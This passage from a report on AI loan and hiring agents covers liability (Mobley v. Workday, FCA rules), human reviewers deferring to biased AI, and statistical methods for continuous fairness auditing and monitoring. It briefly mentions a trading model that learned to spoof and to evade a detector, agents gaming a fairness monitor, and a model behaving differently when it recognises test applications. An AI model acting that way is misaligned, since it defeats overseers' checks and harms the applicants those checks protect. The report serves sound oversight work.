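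The law treats employees in a similar way. In England and the United States, an employer usually has to compensate people for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Reed and colleagues object that an agent is less predictable than an employee. It may mistake a correlation for a cause, it may take risks that the firm would not, and it can't reliably explain its reasons. These differences are real, but they seem to strengthen the case against the bank. If the bank hired a loan officer it knew to be erratic and unable to explain decisions, most people would blame the bank more for the results.

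The bank has a better defence if the agent is more like a machine. According to Reed and colleagues, responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the owner could foresee the failure and took precautions against it. This standard can reward ignorance, because a firm that monitors its AI closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors can plausibly say it didn't know. Bias that a bank finds while monitoring for its financial regulator could also expose the bank to action under data protection law and the EU AI Act. A bank would gain much less by not looking if it had to answer for unfair results regardless of what it knew.

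In practice, duties to achieve a result are less strict than they sound. Reed and colleagues point out that when a firm has followed its regulator's guidance, the regulator often asks it only to fix the problem for the future. They call this standard due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but much less strict than an absolute duty.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a wrong decision by an agent. Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar test, with careful and competent drivers as the benchmark. The test works less well for fairness. Suppose loan officers refuse 25% of applicants who would have repaid, whatever their group, and the agent refuses 10% of them in group A and 24% in group B. The agent does better than the officers for both groups,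 but it refuses these applicants more than twice as often in group B as in group A. A regulator would need a limit on that difference as well as a human benchmark.

### One refusal and four parties

Suppose the bank bought its loan agent from a software company, the integrator, which built it on a large AI developer's language model. The agent's note about drop-outs led it to require two years of tax returns from a self-employed applicant. The applicant sent only one year's, so the agent refused the loan, though the applicant would have repaid it. A loan officer read the agent's summary and confirmed the refusal.

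| | What they knew | What they did not know | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Language models can overgeneralise from a few cases | Which lenders would use the model, and what notes it would write for them | Trained and tested the model to reduce this fault, and warned customers about it |
| Integrator | How the agent's memory worked, and that lenders would use it | The developer's unpublished test results, and who would apply to this bank | Blocked notes about groups of people, or made the agent wait for someone to approve them |
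| Bank | Who applied, who dropped out and who repaid | How the agent chose which notes to retrieve | Read the notes, compared requests across groups, or switched the memory off |
| Loan officer | The applicant's file and the agent's summary | That the note existed, and that salaried applicants faced no such demand | Accepted other proof of income, or overruled the refusal |

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm may not learn of risks that arise earlier in such a chain. Suppliers keep information confidential, they may not know they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when the parts work together. Here, the language model, the memory feature and the bank's wish to verify irregular incomes were each defensible, but together they caused the harm.

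Only the officer signed the refusal, but the officer had the least chance of preventing the pattern behind it. The bank was best placed to discover the problem, because only the bank could compare self-employed applicants with salaried ones. The integrator could probably have fixed it most cheaply. Suppose a hundred lenders use its agent. If the integrator builds one control on notes for £50,000, the cost is £500 per lender, whereas separate controls at £10,000 each would cost the lenders £1 million in total.

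In theory, the lenders could pay the integrator to add the control. But a small lender may have to accept the integrator's standard contract, and it can't ask for protection against a risk that nobody has told it about.

The best party for the applicant to claim against may therefore not be the one that should bear the final cost. It makes sense for the applicant to claim against the bank, which made the decision and holds the records, and for the bank to recover money from any supplier that contributed to the error. Otherwise, someone refused a £12,000 loan would have to work out which of three companies was at fault before seeking a remedy.

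### Can an applicant sue the vendor?

An American case is testing whether applicants can also sue a supplier directly. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies screening software, instead of the employers that use it. Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He says one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

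Federal laws against job discrimination cover employers, and they define an employer to include "any agent of" one. Here "agent" has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's claims proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating traditional functions such as hiring to a third party. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated part of hiring to Workday, and that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

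Lin rejected Mobley's other theories because he had not plausibly shown that Workday was an employment agency or that it intended employers to discriminate. His federal case therefore rests on the software's disparate impact. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, because a court at that stage takes the claimant's allegations as true.

A vendor whose software only sorts applicants by the employer's own rules has a good argument that it isn't legally the employer's agent. That argument would be weaker for a vendor whose AI agent takes part in the decision by choosing what to ask each applicant and whom to reject.

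In the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday objected that employers used its features in different ways. Lin answered that the applicants had allegedly all faced the same policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them, which was enough for a preliminary decision.

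The software in the case predates today's AI agents. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match with labels such as "strong" or "low". But Mobley also alleges that a second tool can adapt, by detecting that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommending them less often. Workday told the court, without presenting evidence, that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features.

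In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's law did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it would expose the company to the laws of every state instead.

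More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and not to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that it "made none of the decisions" at issue, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and each chooses and configures its own features, so a court could decide only job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent.

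Workday adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end in rejection or silence, so applicants' accounts could sound alike even if older applicants' rejection rates differed between the two groups of employers. Equal rejection rates for older applicants would be strong evidence against the claim, but the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case don't include it.

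The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no judge has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. If Workday wins, each applicant may have to show separately which employer used which feature on which application. An applicant challenging an adaptive agent might also need to know what the agent had learned by the time it assessed the application.

### Named managers in Britain

British financial regulators hold the firm that serves the customer, and named people inside it, responsible. The FCA restated this on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs,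 in real time and under stress.

Firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules on how they treat customers. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), they must avoid foreseeable harm, and existing rules require them to monitor customers' outcomes and fix problems. Whether harm was foreseeable depends on what the bank could have known, which is again open to dispute. The duty to monitor outcomes helps to resolve this, because a bank that compared results for self-employed and salaried applicants would learn about the harm even if it had not predicted it.

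Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named individuals are accountable for defined areas of a firm's business. They must be able to show that they took "reasonable steps", as Finn, Stringer and Nakvi explain in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* The regime never required the head of lending to approve every loan, so delegating to an agent does not breach it. But a manager who took reasonable steps can avoid personal blame even if the agent treated people unfairly, and then only the bank is accountable.

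It is unclear what would count as reasonable steps when an agent writes its own notes. The Mills Review leaves the managers' regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, although the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA has published findings on good and poor practice, but a lawyer in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) says they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. At a minimum, the head of lending should probably be able to say who reads the agent's notes, how often, and who can switch the agent off.

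The FCA's approach does cover some suppliers. Albu reports that a company whose agent carries out regulated activities, such as credit broking, needs authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider. A product that at first only presents information may need authorisation later, as its functions grow. An integrator that only supplies software to an authorised bank would probably remain outside these rules, and the bank would still answer for what the software did.

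### Should suppliers share the liability?

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects to leaving so much of the burden with the organisations that use AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the committee says developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to these deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are not best placed to spot risks. It wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible, and calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

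The committee's criticism applies to AI in general and fits some deployers better than others. A large bank can test an agent thoroughly and negotiate with its suppliers, while a small employer that buys a recruitment agent may be able to do neither. The committee's principle also doesn't always place responsibility on the developer of the underlying model. In the loan example, the developer knew the least about lending, and the integrator could control what the agent stored much better. Making the developer liable for every misuse of a general-purpose model would punish it for choices it couldn't see, but letting it conceal known faults would be equally hard to defend.

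Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and bring its suppliers into the system in two ways. The first is through contracts. The FCA's outsourcing rules already require firms to ensure that suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect their service, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. Such terms should oblige the loan agent's integrator to tell the bank before replacing the language model. The existing rules have encouraged outsourcing companies to offer special terms to financial firms, but Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of agents to resist similar terms because an agent's unwanted actions are hard to predict.

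The other way is to regulate suppliers directly. Under a UK regime that began in 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. A designated supplier must assess itself every year and test how it would cope with serious incidents. This could help if a model used by many banks stopped working, but it would do little for the self-employed applicant, because an agent can treat thousands of people unfairly without threatening the financial system.

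Microsoft funded the research and sells AI to regulated firms, so a call to regulate suppliers does not obviously serve its interests. Reed and colleagues also suggest that only the major AI providers may have the expertise to analyse system-wide risks, and that regulators might require them to do it. That might suit Microsoft better, since regulators would then depend on the suppliers they were supposed to be checking.

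### How far do people follow a biased AI?

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight. A reviewer gives the applicant a person to appeal to, but reduces bias only if they notice and correct it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do so when they screen CVs.

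Their final data cover 528 people in the United States, who made 1,526 sets of choices across 16 occupations. Half the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four had CVs of similar quality, with names and club memberships that signalled race. Two of these candidates were white and two belonged to one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him therefore had to favour either the white candidates or the other group, by two to one.

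The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias. They based the moderate bias towards white candidates on how three real language models had ranked CVs, then reversed it to favour the other group. The table shows how often participants chose a white majority, with the AI's rate of favouring white candidates in brackets.

| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
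|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
| Always white candidates | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Always the other group | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

When the bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. When the AI recommended only one group, they resisted a little but still followed its recommendations at least 85% of the time. A bank or employer that relied on reviewers like these would remove little of the AI's bias, even though a person signed off on each decision.

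The experiment probably makes people look more compliant than they would be in some real cases. Because the qualified candidates were about equally good, participants lost nothing by following the AI, and someone in a hurry might sensibly use its advice to break a tie. The study does not show that a recruiter would pass over a much better candidate on the AI's advice. Still, discrimination is hardest to see in a single decision when the candidates are close, and review did little to correct it in those cases.

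Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, with different amounts of bias, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Participants were members of the public, not professional recruiters, although an exploratory analysis found no sign that hiring experience made people more resistant.

An implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, may have helped. Participants who took the test before screening CVs made less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards. The difference was about 13%, much smaller than the effect of severely biased recommendations. The evidence is also weak, because the order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so Wilson and colleagues suggest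 that other reminders about stereotypes might work too.

Distrust of the AI gave only partial protection. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when the AI always followed common stereotypes, with white candidates in well-paid jobs and others in poorly paid ones. When it always did the opposite, their choices changed by 49.3%. They seem to have resisted only the bias they expected. This is a serious weakness if an agent learns its own stereotypes, as the models in Toma City did. A loan officer may be alert to racial bias but have no reason to suspect a bias against people who send one year of tax returns.

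### Reviewing an agent that takes many steps

Someone reviewing a single recommendation can at least see the whole decision, but an agent's decision can involve many steps. Suppose the loan agent handles 500 applications a day and takes 20 steps on each. Reviewing all 10,000 steps at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours a day. The bank would need more than ten officers to keep up, so it might save little by using an agent.

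Reviewing only the final decisions would take less time, about 42 hours at five minutes each, or one working day for about five officers. But an officer who opened the self-employed applicant's file would find a missing tax return and a low estimate of income, and the refusal would look correct. The unfair step came earlier, when the agent demanded a document it would not have demanded from a salaried applicant.

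Reed and colleagues say that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. The officer had the authority to overrule the agent but could not see why it had asked for the tax returns, a problem that more training in lending would not have solved.

The bank could make better use of its officers by requiring the agent to get approval before making any unusual request for documents. An officer could then question the request while the applicant still had time to offer other evidence. This works only if such requests are rare. If the agent asked for approval 200 times a day, officers would probably start to approve everything, just as most of Wilson's participants followed the AI.

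Officers could also decide some cases without seeing the agent's answer. In Wilson's experiment, people who saw no recommendation showed no significant racial preference, so their independent choices could have revealed the AI's bias. Deciding 25 randomly chosen applications a day, at 20 minutes each, would take an officer a little over eight hours and give the bank 500 independent decisions after 20 working days. If officers disagreed with the agent far more often about self-employed applicants, the bank would have reason to look for the cause. The officers would have to read the original documents, because the agent's summary could pass its errors on to them. They would also have to consider whether each document was necessary, or they would refuse the same people as the agent for the same missing tax return.

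Reed and colleagues conclude that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that firms also need technical limits on what the agent can do. A cap on document requests, for example, protects every applicant, including those whose files no officer opens. Someone at the bank must still choose the cap, decide how many files an officer reviews a day, and make sure that logs show what the agent did. If an officer has only five minutes and the agent's own summary to review a file, it is fair to hold the manager who decided this was enough responsible for a pattern of unfair refusals, but not the officer.

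## How would continuous auditing work?

Continuous auditing is repeated or constant testing of a deployed system's decisions against stated limits. It is meant to catch slow changes in how an agent treats a group, which a loan officer reviewing files one by one can miss and a yearly audit may find months too late. At the hypothetical bank, software would compare the loan agent's treatment of different groups of applicants as it made decisions, and raise an alarm once the evidence of unequal treatment was strong enough. The statistical methods for this are more developed than the rules about whose data the bank may use and who must act on an alarm.

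### What the bank would log

An auditor can test only what the bank has recorded. For each step the agent takes, the log must include the time, the model versions, the notes the agent retrieved from memory, the tools it used and what it asked of the applicant. It must also include the final offer or refusal and the name of anyone who approved it. Records of applicants who gave up must stay in the log. Separate software, not the agent, should write the entries.

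De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would add a register of every agent, with its version, owner and purpose, and a map of the data, models and tools that agents share. An auditor who noticed a sudden change in loan decisions could then see that the bank had just retrained a fraud check used in those decisions.

The log also has to be hard to falsify. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) calls for audit logs that nobody can alter. A common technique is to give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later code. This exposes tampering, but it can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

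Storing the agent's log is cheap. If the agent handles 500 applications a day in 20 steps each, and logs one entry per step, it produces 2.5 million entries in a year of 250 working days. At 10 kilobytes per entry, that is 25 gigabytes, which is less than many phones can store.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a log detailed enough to explain a refusal contains an applicant's finances. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that 30 experts at a workshop described this as a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable are also a form of surveillance. They suggest layered logs that give different people different access. An auditor of the loan agent might see each applicant's group, the steps taken and the result, but no names or bank statements. A regulator investigating a complaint could open one full file. The bank could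 also delete routine entries sooner than those it needs as evidence.

### Data on group membership

To compare groups, the bank has to know who belongs to each one, but it is unclear whether it may keep this information for a test with no fixed end. The EU AI Act requires such data to be deleted once the bias is corrected, but doesn't define when that happens if the audit runs for as long as the agent does. American lenders also face limits on asking about race.

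A lender can instead guess each applicant's group from names and addresses, but wrong guesses make the gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose the agent approves 50% of one group and 31% of another, as in the earlier example, and the groups are the same size. If the lender assigns 20% of each group to the wrong one, it will measure approval rates of about 46% and 35%, a gap of 11 points instead of the true 19.

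Invented applications need no such data, but they can't replace a test on real people, who may give up.

### Choosing the limit

The bank then needs to choose a measure and decide how large a gap between groups it will tolerate. It could compare the groups' approval rates across all applicants, or only among applicants with similar incomes and debts, which would remove some innocent explanations for a gap. It could make the same comparison for interest rates, requests for documents and the share of applicants who abandon their applications.

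Testing for perfect equality is impractical, because with enough data any test will detect a gap between 50% and 49.5%. The bank therefore needs to set a tolerance, either as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. Approval rates of 50% and 45% differ by five points, as do rates of 10% and 5%, but the ratios are 0.9 and 0.5. A limit in percentage points would treat both pairs alike, while the four-fifths rule would flag only the second pair. The bank should write down its choice before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to choose a limit that the agent already meets.

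### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Running an ordinary significance test every week would produce so many false alarms that staff would soon learn to ignore them. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agent is fair. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the bank would average two or three a year.

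Adding each week's data to the old data and testing again doesn't help. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary statistical test as results arrive is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

The bank could make each test stricter than the one before. If it starts at a significance level of 2.5% and halves the level every time, the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5%. But by the tenth test the level is about 0.005%, so the bank would need very strong evidence to detect a problem that began in the third month, and an adaptive agent is quite likely to develop problems late.

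### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a better method. Imagine a sceptic who starts with £1 and bets that the agent favours group A over group B. The sceptic looks at one applicant from each group at a time, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. After each pair,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ*(*A* − *B*))

where *A* and *B* are the two results and *λ* is the share of the money at stake, which the sceptic must choose before seeing them. With *λ* at 0.38, the money grows by 38% if the agent approves only the applicant from group A and shrinks by 38% if it approves only the one from group B. If both get the same answer, nothing changes. The alarm sounds when the money reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 5%, that is £20.

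If the agent approves both groups at the same rate, the sceptic is as likely to lose 38% as to gain 38%, so the bets make no profit on average. This is true however the sceptic decides when to stop.

This is why the guarantee holds however often the bank looks. Suppose the sceptic stops on reaching £20. If this happened more than 5% of the time with a fair agent, the sceptic would finish with more than 0.05 × £20 = £1 on average, since the money can never fall below zero. That would be a profit, which is impossible, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. The bank can therefore check the total every hour for ten years, stop early, or carry on after an unclear month.

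If the agent is unfair, the sceptic's money tends to grow. Suppose the agent approves 50% of group A and 31% of group B. It then approves only the group A applicant in 34.5% of pairs and only the group B applicant in 15.5%. The best fixed bet is 0.38, and the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth rises by an average of 0.037 per pair. At that rate, it takes about 81 pairs to rise by the required log 20, or about 3.0. The table gives this and similar calculations for the best fixed bet, with *α* at 5%, though real audits would be shorter or longer by chance.

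| What the test looks for | Pairs needed at 50% and 31% | Pairs needed at 50% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap | about 80 | about 1,200 |
| Any gap, with 20% of people in the wrong group | about 220 | about 3,300 |
| A gap of more than five points | about 180 | Within the limit |
| A ratio below 0.8 | about 290 | Within the limit |

To allow for the five-point tolerance, Chugg and colleagues split the starting money between two games, one for each direction of unfairness, and subtract the tolerance from the sceptic's winnings. The alarm level doubles to £40. Multiplying *A* by 0.8 adapts the formula to the four-fifths rule, because the bet is then profitable only if group B's approval rate is less than 80% of group A's.

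Small gaps can do more harm than large ones before the alarm sounds, because they take longer to detect. With a 19-point gap over 80 pairs, about 15 people in group B miss out on a loan they would have received at group A's approval rate. That number rises to about 60 with a five-point gap over 1,200 pairs.

Nobody knows the best stake in advance, and a bad one can hide a real gap. If the sceptic stakes 0.38 when the rates are 50% and 45%, a typical sceptic has about 15p left after 100 pairs. The method therefore starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after every pair. Detecting a gap this way takes longer than the table suggests, but the adjustments don't weaken the guarantee against false alarms.

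Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance. Repeated ordinary tests were faster in a few cases, but only when they gave false alarms more than half the time. The betting test nearly always beat the tests that became stricter each time. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test still detected the change and kept false alarms within the limit, while even the stricter tests sometimes exceeded it.

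The test can miss a gap that opens and then closes. It also can't distinguish a change in the agent from a change in who applies.

Two features make the test practical for a bank. The auditor doesn't need a random sample of applicants, as long as the log records how likely each case was to be selected. The method can use those probabilities to reweight the results, though this makes the test slower. The test can also continue from a few running totals, so the bank could delete the record of each person's group after scoring the pair. This would reduce the privacy problem, but nobody could then recheck the result or look for bias against a different group.

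### Newer tests

Auditors can use the betting test to flag an agent as unfair, but not to declare it fair. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test that allows both, for outside auditors who can only submit cases and see the answers. After each case, the test compares whether the results fit better with a gap within the tolerance or a gap beyond it, and it stops when one fits clearly better.

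The researchers audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They allowed a gap of up to five points between men and women and checked at most 4,000 cases per run. When the gap was about 17 points, the test detected the breach in all 20 runs, after an average of about 200 cases. When the gap was about 9 points, it needed about 2,400 cases, and more than a quarter of runs were inconclusive. The test never wrongly cleared either model. With access to the models' internal scores, it needed about 700 cases instead of 2,400, but it then measured the gap in scores rather than in decisions.

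Stopping early saves money if each case is expensive, but it makes the test less accurate. On the models with a 9-point gap, a test that always used all 4,000 cases was right at least 95% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for the early-stopping test. Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their stopping levels from a simpler problem, so their test, unlike the betting test, has no guaranteed maximum rate of false alarms.

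Zhou and colleagues extend betting to auditors who choose cases as they go. The sceptic bets against the claim that the system performs acceptably for every group above a certain size. An auditor who suspects that the loan agent makes mistakes with self-employed people over 60 can examine more of their cases, then switch to another group if the suspicion seems wrong. Some of Zhou and colleagues' audits reached a firm conclusion after only 20 cases.

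Failing this kind of audit is strong evidence that a system has a problem, but passing shows only that this auditor didn't find one. A pass therefore means little if the auditor was weak. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing can eventually certify a system for all groups, but only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find a failing group when one exists.

A manager may prefer an estimate to an alarm for day-to-day use. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that report the current size of a gap, with a margin of error that narrows as decisions accumulate. The method assumes that the system is a Markov chain, in which what happens next depends only on the current state. The loan agent would meet this assumption only if the state included everything in its memory.

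### Watching for drift

Some monitors are designed to detect a change rather than judge the whole record. An old industrial method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of how far each result exceeds an allowance, with a minimum of zero. Suppose the allowance is a five-point gap and the alarm sounds at 20. A weekly gap of 3 points adds nothing, however long it lasts. If the gap jumps to 12 points, the total rises by 7 a week and the alarm sounds in the third week.

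Because CUSUM doesn't let past good behaviour offset later problems, it can react quickly after a long fair period, but it will eventually give a false alarm. Its users therefore report the average time between false alarms and the time it takes to detect a real change. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps between groups of patients in clinical risk models and reports both figures. It notes that few others have done this for fairness in clinical AI, and calls its attempt "an initial probe, well short of a validated clinical monitoring tool".

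A fairness monitor detects only the gaps it was set up to measure. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a broader statistic, *M*₂, which compares what agents do with what the bank expected them to do:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / log 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expected and observed shares of each kind of action. If *p* is an action's expected share, *q* its observed share and *m* the average of the two, then

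*D* = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

*M*₂ is 1 when the shares match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the bank expects the loan agent to ask 20% of applicants for extra documents, but the agent starts asking 40%. *M*₂ falls only to about 0.965. A manager could easily take that for a good score, so the bank has to work out from past data how large a fall is unusual.

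The statistic can also miss discrimination completely. If two groups are the same size and the agent goes from asking 20% of each for documents to asking 5% of group A and 35% of group B, the overall share is still 20% and *M*₂ stays at exactly 1. To detect the change, the bank would have to calculate *M*₂ separately for each group, which again requires data on group membership.

In a simulation, *M*₂ warned a median of 65 steps before agents broke a rule, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. Both monitors received 400 decisions per step and were allowed the same rate of false alarms.

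This result depends on how De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues built the simulation. In every case of drift, the agents spent 70 steps changing their mix of harmless actions before they began to do more of the prohibited one, so a monitor that tracks all actions was bound to detect the drift sooner. If an agent went straight to the prohibited action, the advantage would probably disappear. The researchers describe the simulation as deliberately constructed and propose comparing *M*₂ with simpler methods such as CUSUM on real agents.

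### Can software judge the agent?

An auditor can easily count approvals, but has to read the conversations to check things like whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or pressed an applicant for irrelevant details. No human could read every conversation, so several researchers propose having software read them.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) argues for "governance from metrics", in which a firm constantly measures its compliance as a score instead of receiving a verdict once. In Dussert's design, several language models act as judges, and each scores an AI system's answers for a given task on criteria such as privacy or transparency. The scores are then combined using weights the firm chooses. An AI system that scores below the minimum on any criterion can't be used for that task. When the judges disagree strongly, a person decides.

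Dussert tested four small language models as judges, and none was reliable enough for this job. On 49 cases with four yes-or-no questions each, the judges agreed with the known answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Changing the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement on privacy by 25 percentage points. Some judges described a violation correctly in their reasoning and then marked the answer as compliant.

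Suppose a judge correctly classifies 69% of faulty conversations and 69% of those without faults, and 10 of the loan agent's 1,000 conversations are faulty. The judge would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 307 others. Staff would have to read more than 300 conversations to find those 7, and would miss the other 3.

Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%, but Dussert chose the judges using the same cases, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Larger models might do much better, since these judges were small enough to run on a laptop. Fairness between groups was not one of the five criteria, and Dussert has not tested the system's drift detection in real use.

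Language models used as judges can also have the same faults as the agents they assess. Dussert cites a study of 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations in which language models preferred applications written by a model from their own family, though Dussert's own judges showed no such preference. An auditor can reduce this risk by using models from different companies, and can avoid it by using ordinary software to measure approval rates, prices and document requests.

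Kurshan and colleagues go further and propose a network of auditing software, some of it made up of AI agents. It would work in four places:

- beside each model, where it could block an action within milliseconds
- at the level of the firm, combining reports from all its models
- at the regulator, which would receive anonymised data from many firms
- with independent auditors, who would run their own checks.

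A lender might install a ready-made module for equal credit law, and the regulator could update the rules in every lender's software at once. But anonymised totals pooled across lenders would not show whether the same person had been refused by every lender.

The proposal remains a design. Its one case study, on spoofing (placing fake orders to move a market price), combines results from earlier experiments. In one, a trading model learned to spoof, but when researchers added a detector, the model could avoid detection only by trading honestly. An agent checked by a fairness monitor might pass without acting fairly, because it can satisfy one measure of fairness while failing another.

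### Gaming, late outcomes and small groups

For example, Pitsiorlas and colleagues examined a model trained for demographic parity, which in this case meant predicting high incomes equally often for men and women. It would have passed an audit that tested only for this, because the two rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points. But the share of true high earners it identified differed between men and women by 32 points.

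A bank could meet a limit on approval rates in a similar way, by offering the disadvantaged group more loans that are very small or very expensive, so an audit should test prices and amounts as well as approvals. An auditor who can switch between groups without warning, as Zhou and colleagues allow, is harder to prepare for than one who runs the same test every month. A language model may recognise invented applications as a test and behave differently. Comparing its answers to them with its answers to similar real applicants would help to reveal this.

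Equality of opportunity is hard to audit for another reason. It depends on repayment, which takes years and which the bank sees only for people it approved. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found this kind of audit harder even when all the outcomes were available, because it can use only people with a good outcome. With a gap of about 8 points and a tolerance of 5, at least 70% of their runs ended without a verdict.

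The bank can still test approvals, prices, document requests and drop-outs within days. These tests would catch many of the faults an agent could develop, such as asking one group for more paperwork, long before any loan went bad. The bank can later use repayment records to check whether the tests missed something.

Small groups take longer to audit. If only two members of a group apply each week, collecting 80 pairs takes 40 weeks. The bank could accept a 20% chance of a false alarm for such groups, which lowers the alarm level to £5 and the number of pairs to about 43. But it probably wants to compare many groups, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Splitting a 5% chance of a false alarm equally among ten comparisons raises each alarm level to £200 and the number of pairs to about 143.

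Lenders that use the same vendor's agent could pool their results to get larger samples, although the agent may have learned different things at each bank. For very small groups, testing the agent on invented applications may be the only quick option. A bank that reports "no alarm" for a group should also report how many people in that group applied, since the absence of an alarm after ten applications is not evidence that the agent is fair.

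### Who sees the results, and who pays the auditor?

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues divide the work among three groups of staff, as banks already do for other risks. Those who run the agent watch the daily results and are responsible for how customers fare. Risk and compliance staff set the limits and challenge the figures. Internal auditors check whether the monitoring works, and the board remains accountable for the whole process. This stops the team that benefits from the agent from setting its own limits, but everyone involved still works for the bank.

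The researchers, who work for Santander, acknowledge that a firm has an incentive to find that its own controls work. They want firms to register their tests in advance, give regulators the raw records, and bring in academics who are free to publish any result. They also warn that a firm could produce all the right documents without changing what it does.

Hiring an outside auditor removes only part of the conflict of interest, because a bank that pays for an audit can choose a more lenient firm the next year. No one knows how often this happens with AI audits. The regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all lenders.

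The betting test also leaves an auditor less room to be lenient. Anyone with the log, the order of the pairs and the rule for setting the stakes can recalculate the sceptic's wealth and check whether it passed £20. The auditor still chooses which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a gap to tolerate. Chugg and colleagues warn that a badly designed audit can certify a system as fair while hiding its problems. Publishing those choices before the audit starts would make it harder to pick convenient ones.

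Rejected applicants would normally see none of this. The bank could at least tell someone who complains whether an alarm concerning their group was active when the agent decided their case. This would reveal nothing about other applicants, and if an alarm was active, the person would have a reason to ask for a review.

### What should an alarm trigger?

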